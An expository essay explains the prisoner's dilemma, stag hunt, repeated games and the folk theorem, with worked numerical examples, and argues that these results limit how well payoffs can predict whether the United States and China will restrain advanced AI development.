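# Multiple equilibria and the folk theorem as limits on predicting state behavior

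## What does it take to predict a state's choice from its payoffs?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Political scientists use it to study how states arm, trade, negotiate and fight. One of its central results, the folk theorem, limits how well a state's interests can predict its behavior. When the same states deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, the same interests can support lasting cooperation, lasting rivalry and much in between. This matters for the current argument over whether the United States and China will restrain their development of advanced AI, because much of that argument rests on inferring what the two states will do from what they want.

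In game theory, a game has players, actions and payoffs. The players here are two states, and the theory treats each as a single chooser, although a real government is made up of people who disagree. The actions are what each state can do. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, so it can reflect security, money, prestige or even concern for foreigners. The payoff structure lists each player's payoff for every combination of actions.

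### A treaty that both states would break

Suppose two states have agreed to hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back (cooperate) or race in secret (defect). If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it wins a commanding lead and gets 5, while the other gets 0. If both race, neither gets the lead, both live with the danger, and each gets 1. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

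| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is the action that gives a player the most, given what the other does. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by racing, so A's best reply is to race. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so A's best reply is still to race. A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, though both would have got 3 by holding back.

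This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at RAND, which took up game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prisoners. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. The only one in the table is for both states to race, because in every other cell at least one state would do better by switching.

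A forecaster needs little information to predict the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the argument uses only the order of the payoffs, so replacing the 5 with 500 changes nothing, and each player has to know only its own payoffs. The prediction requires slightly more if the states' preferences differ. Suppose racing is A's better choice whatever B does, while B would prefer to match A. B will then race too, but only because B knows what A wants and expects A to act on it. Even when racing is the better choice for both states whatever the other does, the forecast assumes that they follow their best replies. Flood and Dresher seem to have doubted that assumption. They thought their game was a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games. Still, if the payoffs are right, the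 states choose once, and each does what serves it best, a forecaster can firmly predict that both will race.

### A treaty that both would keep, given trust

The game changes if racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that each state would rather both hold back than race alone. Holding back alone is still the worst outcome. This game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together or chase a hare alone. The payoffs below come from *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001), which gives each hunter 4 for catching the deer together, 3 for chasing a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for waiting for the deer alone.

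| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A's best reply is to hold back (4 against 3). If B races, A's best reply is to race (3 against 0). So there are two pure equilibria, in which each state chooses one action with certainty: both hold back, or both race. In a third equilibrium, each state randomises and holds back with probability 3/4. Both states prefer the equilibrium in which both hold back, but they won't necessarily play it, since a state that holds back alone gets nothing.

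A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B holding back. Racing gives A 3 for sure, and holding back gives it 4*p* on average, so holding back is better on average only if *p* is above 3/4. Skyrms notes that a pessimist will take the safe option, and so will a merely cautious player who thinks the other equally likely to do either. Two pairs of states with identical payoffs could therefore behave in opposite ways, if the states in one pair each think the other 90 per cent likely to hold back and those in the second pair think it only 60 per cent likely. An observer could not tell the two pairs apart from the payoff table. Theorists have proposed rules for choosing between such equilibria, including payoff dominance and risk dominance, but here the first selects holding back and the second selects racing.

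The size of the payoffs now matters too. If holding back together were worth 10 instead of 4, a state would need only a 30 per cent chance of the other's cooperation to make restraint worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman (2024) rely on this effect in *The Manhattan Trap* when they argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, is a stag hunt (they call it a trust dilemma). The worse the race, the less confidence each side needs in the other, so inspections can be less perfect. On their account, inspection changes what each state believes, while the payoffs stay the same.

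A change in one belief can reverse a state's choice even when its payoffs stay the same. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it abstains. Suppose also that it considers any result of China building one as disastrous as losing control of its own. If its priority is survival, it will build, because building carries the lower risk of disaster. If it instead put the chance of China building one at 5 per cent, it would abstain.

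Papers disagree about which of the two tables fits AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can stand in for people at most mental work. In this model, a state's security is its own capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the label. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive both games from one model. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from racing against a rival who holds back is larger than the shared risk that racing creates. If the gain is smaller, the states face a coordination problem with two equilibria. A forecaster who misjudges how dangerous a government believes AI to be can therefore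 choose the wrong game before considering equilibria at all. Even if everyone agreed on the first table, it would give a firm prediction only for states that choose once.

### When the states will meet again

States rarely make a choice only once. They review budgets every year, watch each other's laboratories and data centres, and negotiate again. A repeated game models this by having the same players play the same game, called the stage game, round after round.

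In a single round, A picks an action, but in a repeated game it picks a strategy, which is a complete plan for what to do first and after every possible history of play. Before the second round there are four possible histories (both held back, both raced, only A raced, only B raced), and before the third there are sixteen. Including the opening move, a plan for three rounds covers 21 decisions with two options each, so each state has 2,097,152 possible plans. One is "always race". Another is grim trigger, which means holding back until either state races, then racing in every later round.

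To compare plans, a state has to weigh payoffs that arrive at different times. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round's payoffs relative to this round's. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a government values a guaranteed payoff next year at 95 per cent of the same payoff now, and thinks it 90 per cent likely that the contest will still be going, then δ is 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. With AI, the chance that the contest continues may matter more than impatience. Abraham and colleagues build a repeated version of their model in which the arrival of AGI ends the game, so a belief that AGI is close reduces the weight of later rounds, just as impatience does.

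A constant payoff *v* in every round, for ever, is worth

*V* = *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* + δ³*v* + …

The terms after the first add up to δ times the whole sum, so *V* = *v* + δ*V*, which gives *V* = *v*/(1 − δ). A payoff of 3 per round is worth 30 when δ is 0.9 and 7.5 when δ is 0.6.

Skyrms uses this sum to show how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt, and his method works on the first table above. Suppose δ is 0.6 and each state has only two plans, grim trigger and always race. Two states that play grim trigger cooperate forever and get 7.5 each. Two states that always race get 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, each. If one state always races and the other plays grim trigger, the racer gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 6.5. The other state gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 1.5.

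| | B plays grim trigger | B always races |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **A always races** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Racing is no longer the best reply to every strategy. It is the best reply to a state that always races, but grim trigger is the best reply to grim trigger. With these numbers, A should cooperate if it thinks B is more likely than not to be playing grim trigger. The stage game has not changed, but its single firm prediction has become two possible outcomes that depend on what each state believes about the other. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but as Skyrms points out, this does not remove the difficulty, because each state still needs a reason to trust the other.

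If both states know which round is the last, the payoffs again predict that both will race. Neither state can punish the other after the final round, so both race in it. Since they will race then whatever happens earlier, neither gains by holding back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A forecaster therefore needs to find out whether the states know when the interaction will end, as well as how patient they are.

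### Threats worth carrying out

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on threats, but a Nash equilibrium can include threats that a state would be better off not carrying out. Suppose B decides first whether to race, and A has threatened to bomb B's data centres if it does. B gets 2 if it holds back. If B races and A lets it pass, B gets 3 and A gets 1. If A bombs, there is a war and each gets −5. "B holds back, and A bombs if B races" is a Nash equilibrium, because B would lose by racing and A loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But if B did race, A would get 1 by letting it pass and −5 by bombing, so B has good reason not to believe the threat.

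In 1965, Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium whose threats and promises would be worth carrying out after every possible history, including those the players never expect. The bombing threat fails this test, but grim trigger passes it when both states play it with the payoffs and δ above. Once either state has raced, each expects the other to race forever. Racing is the best reply to that, so neither could do better by calling off the punishment. Always racing also passes, for the same reason, so the test rules out bluffs but still allows both the peaceful future and the hostile one.

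To predict a state's choice, a forecaster needs to know more than the payoffs. It also matters whether the states expect to go on dealing with each other, how much weight they give to later rounds, and whether each can see what the other has done, since a plan that punishes racing is useless to a state that cannot detect racing. The hardest thing to know is what each state expects of the other. Skyrms remarks that players stuck on the safe option will move to the cooperative one only if their expectations of each other change, and that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain what would change them.

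### What a model is for

How much this matters depends on what a model is for. *Repeated Games and the Prediction Problem*, a set of lecture notes from Game Theory 101, separates advice about what people should do from explanation and prediction of what they actually do, and treats the folk theorem as a problem for explanation and prediction. For relations between states, it helps to distinguish three uses instead.

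A model can clarify an argument. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, chiefly that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and ask what else follows from them. Abraham and colleagues offer their model for comparing strategies and for distinguishing risks that come from the technology itself from those that come from the incentives to hurry. Having several equilibria is no obstacle to this kind of work, because finding that a situation has two stable outcomes when everybody had assumed one teaches us something new about the argument.

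A model can also help explain past behavior. Suppose two rivals kept an arms agreement for twenty years. An analyst can show that their restraint was an equilibrium, which explains how it could last without a world government to enforce it. But if the rivals had armed heavily instead, the same payoffs could have explained that too. The explanation is only as good as the separate evidence, such as minutes, intelligence estimates and memoirs, about what each side believed and how it meant to respond to cheating.

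Predicting a state's choice requires evidence of its beliefs before the event, when the archives are closed and those beliefs may still be forming. Many claims about AI end up as predictions of this kind. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. When the paper adds shared risks that build up over time, conditions for cooperation can appear. The two results are compatible if the models are used for clarification, since they show which assumption changes the outcome. To use either result as a forecast, one would have to know which version of the game the two governments believe they are in and, if that version has more than one equilibrium, which one each government expects the other to play.

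## What does the folk theorem prove?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, each state had only two plans, grim trigger and always race, and the payoffs still allowed two opposite futures. Governments have many more plans, and the folk theorem covers every plan a player could adopt. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, every possible set of average payoffs results from some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. The exact version depends on what "possible" and "force" mean.

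### Possible payoffs, and the worst a rival can do

The stage game is again the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Over many rounds, the states can mix the game's four outcomes in any proportions. If they take turns racing alone, each gets 5 in half the rounds and 0 in the other half, an average of 2.5 per round. If they both hold back in half the rounds and both race in the rest, each averages 2.

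Because later rounds count for less, game theorists usually work with a discounted average. They multiply the discounted total of the payoffs by 1 − δ, which gives the constant payoff per round that would produce the same total. When δ is 0.9, the total of 30 for holding back together forever becomes an average of 3.

A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the four results produces it. On a graph with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the feasible pairs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5). The pair (4, 4) lies outside the figure because the two payoffs add up to at most 6 in any round.

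Some feasible payoff pairs cannot arise in equilibrium, because one state could do better by always racing. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. To find A's, suppose B tries only to keep A's payoff down. A's best reply is always to race, which brings it 5 if B holds back but only 1 if B races. Randomising does not help B, because if it holds back with probability *q*, A gets 1 + 4*q* by racing, which is lowest when *q* is 0. So A's minmax payoff is 1, as is B's. A state can secure this much in every round by racing, so no equilibrium can give it a lower average. Game theorists call a payoff individually rational if it is at least as high as the player's minmax payoff.

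The payoff pairs in which both states get more than 1 fill a smaller four-sided figure, with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). At the corner (4⅓, 1), A races alone in two rounds out of three, both states hold back in the third, and B averages exactly what it would get in an open race. Any deal that gave B less would collapse. Individual rationality excludes surprisingly little, since the smaller figure still has two thirds of the area of the larger one.

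### The statement and its proof

The folk theorem proves that, for any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than its minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs if δ is close enough to 1.

The proof for Nash equilibrium is short. The economists Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give it in a few lines, which come to this:

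1. The players follow a schedule of actions that produces the chosen payoffs.
2. If one player departs from the schedule, the others hold it to its minmax payoff in every later round.
3. A player who considers departing weighs a single gain against a lasting loss. The gain cannot be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the table, which is 5 here. If the schedule gives the player *v* per round and its minmax payoff is *m*, the loss is worth δ(*v* − *m*)/(1 − δ).
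4. As δ approaches 1, the loss grows without limit and the gain does not. For δ close enough to 1, nobody departs.

For example, if *v* is 3 and *m* is 1, the loss is worth 18 when δ is 0.9 and 198 when δ is 0.99.

The third step treats *v* as the same in every round, although a schedule may mix different results. To fix this, Fudenberg and Maskin let the players tie their actions to a public lottery, so that expected future payoffs are always the same. Without a lottery, the players can rotate among the results and come as close to the chosen payoffs as they like. If two players depart from the schedule at once, the others can ignore it, since a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand changes by one player at a time.

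The first step makes the largest assumption, which is that every player already expects the same schedule and the same response to a departure from it. The proof shows that once all players share these expectations, none has a reason to act differently. It does not explain where the expectations come from.

### How patient the states have to be

For grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, the required discount factor is easy to find. The earlier comparison at δ = 0.6, between 3 in every round and 5 once followed by 1 forever, works for any δ. Holding back is at least as good if

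3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Grim trigger already holds a state that cheats to its minmax payoff, so no strategy can punish it more harshly. If the discount factor is below 0.5, therefore, no strategy can keep both states holding back in every round.

A threshold of 0.5 is not very demanding. The government in the earlier example, with its 95 per cent weight on next year's payoff, would meet it if it thought the contest was at least 53 per cent likely to continue for another year. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. Raising that payoff from 5 to 500 did not change the prediction for a single round, but in the repeated game it raises the threshold to 497/499, or about 0.996. A forecaster therefore has to know how large each government thinks that payoff would be.

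Less patient states can still sustain some less generous arrangements. Suppose the states take turns racing alone, and both race forever if either departs from the rotation. A state whose turn it is to hold back gets 0 now and 5 in the next round, which is at least as good as both racing forever whenever δ is at least 0.25. At a discount factor of 0.3, the states can therefore average about 2.5 each by taking turns, though they cannot sustain 3 each by always holding back. This result depends on the payoffs, and Fudenberg and Maskin give another prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 0.5.

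The states also have to stay patient. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1996) study a prisoner's dilemma in which the weight players put on the next round starts high and sinks towards 0.5 without reaching it. Cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone cooperator gets −3. If a lone defector gets 5, permanent defection is the only equilibrium result, however slowly the weight sinks. If a lone defector gets 4 and the weight sinks slowly enough, the players can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff. Under the grim-trigger formula, cooperation needs a weight of at least 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and the weight eventually falls below 0.6 but stays above 0.5. Two governments would be in a similar position if they expected their contest to become increasingly likely to end as AGI approached, and their patience today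 would not be enough to predict restraint.

### Three regimes with the same payoffs

Now fix δ at 0.9 and keep the payoffs as they were. Here are three regimes that the two states could settle into:

- Both states race in every round.
- Both states hold back in every round.
- Both states hold back for three rounds, and in the fourth A races while B holds back. Then the cycle starts again.

In the second and third regimes, if either state deviates, both race forever. The third regime might be a treaty that lets A carry out one enormous training run every four years while B abstains. Over each four-year cycle, A gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 5, an average of 3.5, and B gets 3 + 3 + 3 + 0, an average of 2.25.

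A regime is subgame perfect if neither state can gain at any point by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it. The second and third regimes use the grim trigger punishment, which is worth carrying out, so we only need to check the rounds before anyone has departed.

If both always race, a state that holds back once gets 0 instead of 1 and gains nothing later. If both always hold back, staying is worth 30, while racing is worth 5 now plus 9 from later rounds, or 14. In the lopsided regime, B gets 0 when its turn comes to hold back alone, but following the schedule is still worth 21.3 to it, while racing would bring 1 per round, worth 10 in total. B has the strongest incentive to race one round earlier, when A is still holding back and B could take 5 before its bad round. Even then, staying is worth 22.1 and racing 14. A never gets less than 3 per round, so it has even less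 reason to depart.

| Regime | Long-run averages (A, B) | Most tempting moment | Value of staying | Value of departing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always race | 1, 1 | Any round | 10 | 9 |
| Both always hold back | 3, 3 | Any round | 30 | 14 |
| A races alone every fourth round | 3.5, 2.25 | For B, the round before it holds back alone | 22.1 | 14 |

All three regimes pass, so an analyst who knew both states' exact payoffs and discount factors, and was certain that both were rational, still could not say which regime they would be in.

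The theorem shows that selfish states can keep an agreement without an outside enforcer, which refutes the argument that an arms treaty must fail because the stage game is a prisoner's dilemma. But the first regime, the race, is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so repetition never removes it from the list of equilibria. Sorin (2023), in *Aumann and Game Theory*, distinguishes enabling cooperation, which repetition does, from enforcing it, which he calls "an altogether different requirement". He and Robert Aumann proved a result of the second kind in 1989 for two-player games of common interest, where both players want the same outcome, assuming that the players have limited memories and may make mistakes. The prisoner's dilemma is not such a game, since each state's favorite outcome is to race alone.

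The theorem also does not attach probabilities to the equilibria. Two thirds of the feasible area is individually rational, but that does not make any part of it likely, and two states may actually play an equilibrium that takes up a single point. The theorem identifies which payoffs are compatible with the players' incentives. In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, Mailath and Olszewski (2008) write, "The folk theorem is not positive economics." Positive economics is the study of what people in fact do. They add that little is known about which further restrictions on behavior have any predictive power.

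Greater patience makes forecasting harder because it adds equilibria. Taking turns is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.25, permanent restraint once it reaches 0.5, and the lopsided regime once it reaches about 0.71. Racing is an equilibrium at every value of δ. So if an analyst learns that both governments are more far-sighted than they had seemed, cooperation may become possible, but so may more kinds of exploitation, and the analyst still cannot rule out a race.

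### From folklore to credible threats

The name "folk theorem" covers several theorems. Rasmusen (1992) notes that formalizing the idea of many equilibrium outcomes requires defining "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium", and that different definitions have led to different statements. The main versions differ in how believable the threats have to be and how much the players can observe.

*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) traces the name "folk theorem" to the 1950s, when several game theorists conjectured that rational players could cooperate if a game went on long enough. The idea was widely known before anyone published a proof. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, made the same point informally in 1956, arguing that many agreements hold only because the parties expect to lose future agreements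 if they cheat.

Aumann gave the first precise statement and proof in 1959. He proved a more general result about equilibria in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. For groups of one, his result is the folk theorem for Nash equilibrium. His players care about their long-run average payoff and do not discount, so a gain in any single round does not matter to them.

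The early version allows empty threats, such as the threat to bomb data centres described above. This weakness does not appear in the prisoner's dilemma, where the worst punishment is to race. It does appear if each state has a third option, sabotaging the other's data centres. A state that sabotages alone gets −1, and its target gets 0 whether it holds back or races. If both sabotage, each gets −2. Sabotage is never a best reply, so the only equilibrium of a single round is still for both to race. But each state can now hold the other down to 0, so the minmax payoff falls from 1 to 0. In the early proof, A would respond to cheating by B with permanent sabotage, which gives A −1 per round. A could get 1 per round by going back to racing, so B has little reason to believe the threat.

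Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the problem by using milder threats. After any departure, the players go back to an equilibrium of the stage game and stay there. Nobody gains by abandoning this punishment, because each player's action is already a best reply. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that Friedman's strategies are subgame perfect, although he claimed only a Nash equilibrium. The strategies also work with discounting, as long as the players are patient enough. However, Friedman's threats cannot hold a player below its payoff in the stage-game equilibrium. In the original prisoner's dilemma this limit excludes nothing, since that payoff and the minmax payoff are both 1. In the game with sabotage, his version covers payoffs above 1 but not those between 0 and 1.

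In 1976, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, extended the theorem to payoffs down to the minmax level with credible threats, but only for players who do not discount. Their punishments last just long enough to cancel the cheat's gain. A player who fails to punish becomes the next target, as does anyone who then fails to punish that player, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show how this can break down once players discount. In their example, the punisher loses 2 per round while the target gets 0. Each punishment therefore needs a longer one to enforce it, but discounted players care very little about distant rounds, so lengthening a punishment eventually stops making it a stronger deterrent.

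### Down to the minmax payoff

Fudenberg and Maskin's own solution for two players is to punish both of them at once:

1. The players follow the schedule.
2. If either departs, each holds the other to its minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds.
3. If either departs during the punishment, the count starts again.
4. When the punishment has run its course, they go back to the schedule.

The game with sabotage shows what this adds. Suppose that A races alone in four rounds out of five, and that both states hold back in the fifth. B averages 0.6, which is less than the 1 it would get in an open race, so Friedman's threat fails because B would prefer the punishment. Suppose instead that the punishment is a single round of mutual sabotage, after which the schedule restarts, and keep δ at 0.9. At the start of the schedule, when B's prospects are worst, staying is worth 4.8 to B. If B races instead,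 it gets 1, then −2, and then the restarted schedule, which together are worth 3.1. In the fifth round, when racing brings B 5 instead of 3, staying is worth 7.3 and racing 7.1. B also prefers going through with the round of sabotage, worth 2.3, to sitting it out and facing it again, worth 2.1.

The punishment has to be long enough to deter cheating and short enough for both players to see it through. B would not go through with a three-round punishment, because B would lose more in three rounds at −2 than it could expect to gain from the schedule afterwards, and it could get 0 per round by refusing forever. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that a suitable length exists for any feasible payoffs above the minmax level, if the two players are patient enough.

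In this equilibrium, B is worse off than if the two states had raced. By the same theorem, patient states can also be stuck in equilibria that leave both with payoffs below 1. Adding harsher threats to the game therefore helps protect good agreements, but it also makes extortion and mutual ruin stable, although neither of those two outcomes was an equilibrium of a single round.

With three or more players, it may be impossible to punish everyone at once, and the theorem can fail. Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample has three players who each choose one of two options. If all three choose the same option, each gets 1, and otherwise each gets 0. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium with discounting gives the players an average payoff below ¼. However the players randomise, two of them will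 each be at least 50 per cent likely to choose the same option, and the third can get at least ½ × ½ = ¼ by choosing it too. If the worst equilibrium gave less than ¼, this third player could do better by deviating, because they would get at least ¼ in the current round and at least the worst equilibrium's average afterwards.

The trouble is that all three players always get the same payoff, so nobody can punish one of them without punishing all of them, or reward those who did the punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin rule this out with a condition on dimensions: the set of feasible, individually rational payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players. For three players it must be a solid body. In the counterexample it is only a line, running from 0 each to 1 each. When the set is solid, the players can raise or lower one player's payoff slightly without touching the others'. They can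 then use rewards as well as punishments:

1. The players follow the schedule until one of them, *j*, departs.
2. The others hold *j* to its minmax payoff for long enough to wipe out its gain.
3. All the players then move permanently to a new schedule. Player *j* gets less than it did at first, and each of the others gets a small bonus over what it would have got if it had been the one to depart.
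4. If any player *k* departs during the punishment or afterwards, the second phase starts again with *k* as the target.

A player who refuses to help with the punishment avoids some losses for a few rounds, but it becomes the next target and loses its bonus for good. A bonus of 0.2 per round is worth only 2 in total when δ is 0.9, but 20 when δ is 0.99, so very patient players will carry out punishments that hurt them considerably in return for a small bonus each round. For example, members of a coalition might impose painful sanctions on a state that cheated on an AI agreement because those who take part will get better terms afterwards.

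Dilip Abreu, Prajit Dutta and Lones Smith, and separately Quan Wen, later relaxed the condition. In their generalizations, which Benoît and Krishna's synthesis includes, the lower limit can be higher than the ordinary minmax payoff only if some players' payoffs always rise and fall together. Those players have the higher limit, which is the ¼ above in the counterexample.

### When the end is known, or the evidence is noisy

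Fudenberg and Maskin show that the folk theorem's conclusion can hold even without an infinite horizon. A known last round normally makes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma unravel, but they let each player be "crazy" with some tiny probability, meaning that it follows a fixed pattern of cooperation and punishment whatever its interests. If the game is long enough, even a sane player will then follow the pattern for most of the rounds. By changing the kind of craziness that the players suspect, Fudenberg and Maskin can get arbitrarily close to any individually rational payoff. A known end date therefore restores the firm prediction only if each state is sure that the other is rational, and sure that the other is sure of it.

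Benoît and Krishna emphasize whether the players can still threaten each other near the end of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma they cannot, because the last round has only one equilibrium. If the stage game has two equilibria and every player prefers the same one, as in the stag hunt, the players can promise to play the better one at the end and threaten to play the worse one. Benoît and Krishna prove that a folk theorem holds for such games if the number of rounds is finite but large enough.

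All these versions assume that the players see what the others did. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) let them see only a public signal that depends partly on their actions and partly on chance. Their central condition is that the signal can help distinguish which player departed. For any two players, a departure by one must change the probabilities of the signals differently from a departure by the other.

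Suppose three states have promised to hold back and can observe only the total world demand for AI chips. Secret racing makes a high figure more likely by the same amount whichever state does it, so a high figure is evidence of cheating but not of who cheated. The states could respond by all racing for a while, but demand will sometimes be high by accident, and then they will all be punished when no one has cheated. If they could also see each country's electricity use, they could shift payoffs from the likely cheat to the others, which would waste much less than punishing everyone. When the signals help distinguish who cheated in this way and the players are patient enough, they can still sustain any feasible, individually rational payoffs.

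## What can an observer of states still rule out?

The folk theorem describes average payoffs over an endless future, but an observer of two states has only a record of what each did over some number of years. Equilibrium need not restrict such records more tightly than it restricts averages. For instance, no equilibrium gives a state less than its minmax payoff on average, but an equilibrium can include a long run of years in which one state gets less than that, if the state is patient enough and later gains make up for the loss.

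An observer often cannot rule out any finite sequence of actions as inconsistent with equilibrium. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen 1992) treats an outcome as a sequence of actions instead of an average payoff. It proves that any sequence of actions, over any finite number of rounds, can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game if the players are patient enough and the game meets one of two conditions. The first is the dimensionality condition from Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem. The second is that the repeated game has a good equilibrium and, for each player, a worse one that can be used to threaten that player. The repeated prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions.

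The proof is short. Take any record of ten rounds, however strange, and suppose that both states have the following plan:

1. In the first ten rounds, each does exactly what the record says.
2. If both have done so, they hold back together in every later round.
3. If either departs from the record at any point, both race forever.

As in the proof of the folk theorem, a patient enough state would lose more by departing from the record than it could gain, so it follows the record whatever it contains. Rasmusen's example is a five-round sequence that opens with mutual defection and then has each player exploited twice. If the players cooperate in every later round and do not discount future payoffs, their long-run average payoff is the same as if they had cooperated from the start, so an observer cannot infer anything about the first five rounds from it.

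Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma can produce 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different records. If the states are patient enough, each of these records can occur in some equilibrium.

### Ten rounds of exploitation

The condition that states be "patient enough" is restrictive, and the payoffs used so far show how much it excludes. Suppose δ is still 0.9, A races alone for a number of rounds while B holds back and gets 0, and both hold back from then on. If either departs from this plan, both race forever.

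B can always get an average of 1 by racing at once. If it is exploited for *n* rounds before cooperation begins, its average is 3 × 0.9ⁿ. This is 1.05 for ten rounds, so B accepts them, but 0.94 for eleven, so B races. The first round is the hardest for B to accept, because cooperation gets closer with each round. A has no reason to deviate either, because it gets 5 per round while exploiting B and 3 per round afterward.

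B would wait longer for a better reward. Suppose A promises that after the exploitation B may race alone in 55 per cent of rounds, chosen by public lottery, and that both will hold back in the rest. B then averages 4.1 per round in the later phase and will accept thirteen bad rounds first. No promise can make B accept fourteen, because B's later average cannot exceed 4⅓ without pushing A below A's minmax payoff, and 4⅓ × 0.9¹⁴ is 0.99.

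An observer who knew that the discount factor δ was exactly 0.9 could rule out either state beginning by letting the other exploit it for fourteen rounds in a row. If δ were 0.91, this would be possible. Governments do not publish their discount factors, and an analyst who infers B's patience from its tolerance of fourteen years of exploitation cannot then use that patience to explain the tolerance.

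### A model that fits every record

Rasmusen summarises his result as "Nothing can be excluded". This also weakens explanations of past behavior. A record supports a model if the model made that record more likely than alternative models did. In the example above, the two rivals' record of keeping an arms agreement for twenty years fits an equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Any other record would have fitted too, so a historian cannot cite the fit as evidence for the model.

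An observer can test a claim about one particular equilibrium. If two states are playing grim trigger, for example, neither will ever hold back again after the first violation. Subgame perfection also excludes some plans, though it excludes hardly any actions. Rasmusen's example is tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. With the payoffs used here and δ at 0.9, suppose both states play tit-for-tat and B races once. A is then supposed to race while B holds back, and the two swap roles every round after that. This alternation is worth 26.3 to A. If A overlooked the offence, both would go back to holding back, which is worth 30. A would therefore not carry out the punishment, so tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect. But until somebody cheats, two states playing tit-for-tat and two playing grim trigger both show unbroken restraint, so the restriction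 on plans does not help an observer who has seen only restraint.

Rasmusen thinks repeated games have some use, but that a modeller who has found an equilibrium must still show why it is better than the many others. He also advises modellers to examine the assumption of an infinite horizon closely. If one of the folk theorem's conditions does not hold among real states, the list of equilibria may become short enough to be useful to a forecaster.

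### Last rounds and short terms

A known last round has the largest effect, because backward reasoning then leaves racing in every round as the only equilibrium. But few contests between states have a known last round. Rasmusen compares a game that lasts exactly eight rounds with one that may stop after any round and lasts eight on average. After seven rounds, the first has one round left, while the second, if it is still going, should last another eight on average. A constant 12.5 per cent chance of ending after each round gives that average, and by itself reduces δ only to 0.875. Governments that expect advanced AI to end their contest, but can only guess at the year, are closer to the second case. Even a fixed number of rounds may not restore the firm prediction, because *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible again once the players' common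 knowledge of that number is very slightly imperfect.

Cooperation can also survive when everyone knows when the game will end. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) proves the folk theorem for finite games, which relies on each player having two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. The prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, but a small change to its payoff table is enough to make it do so.

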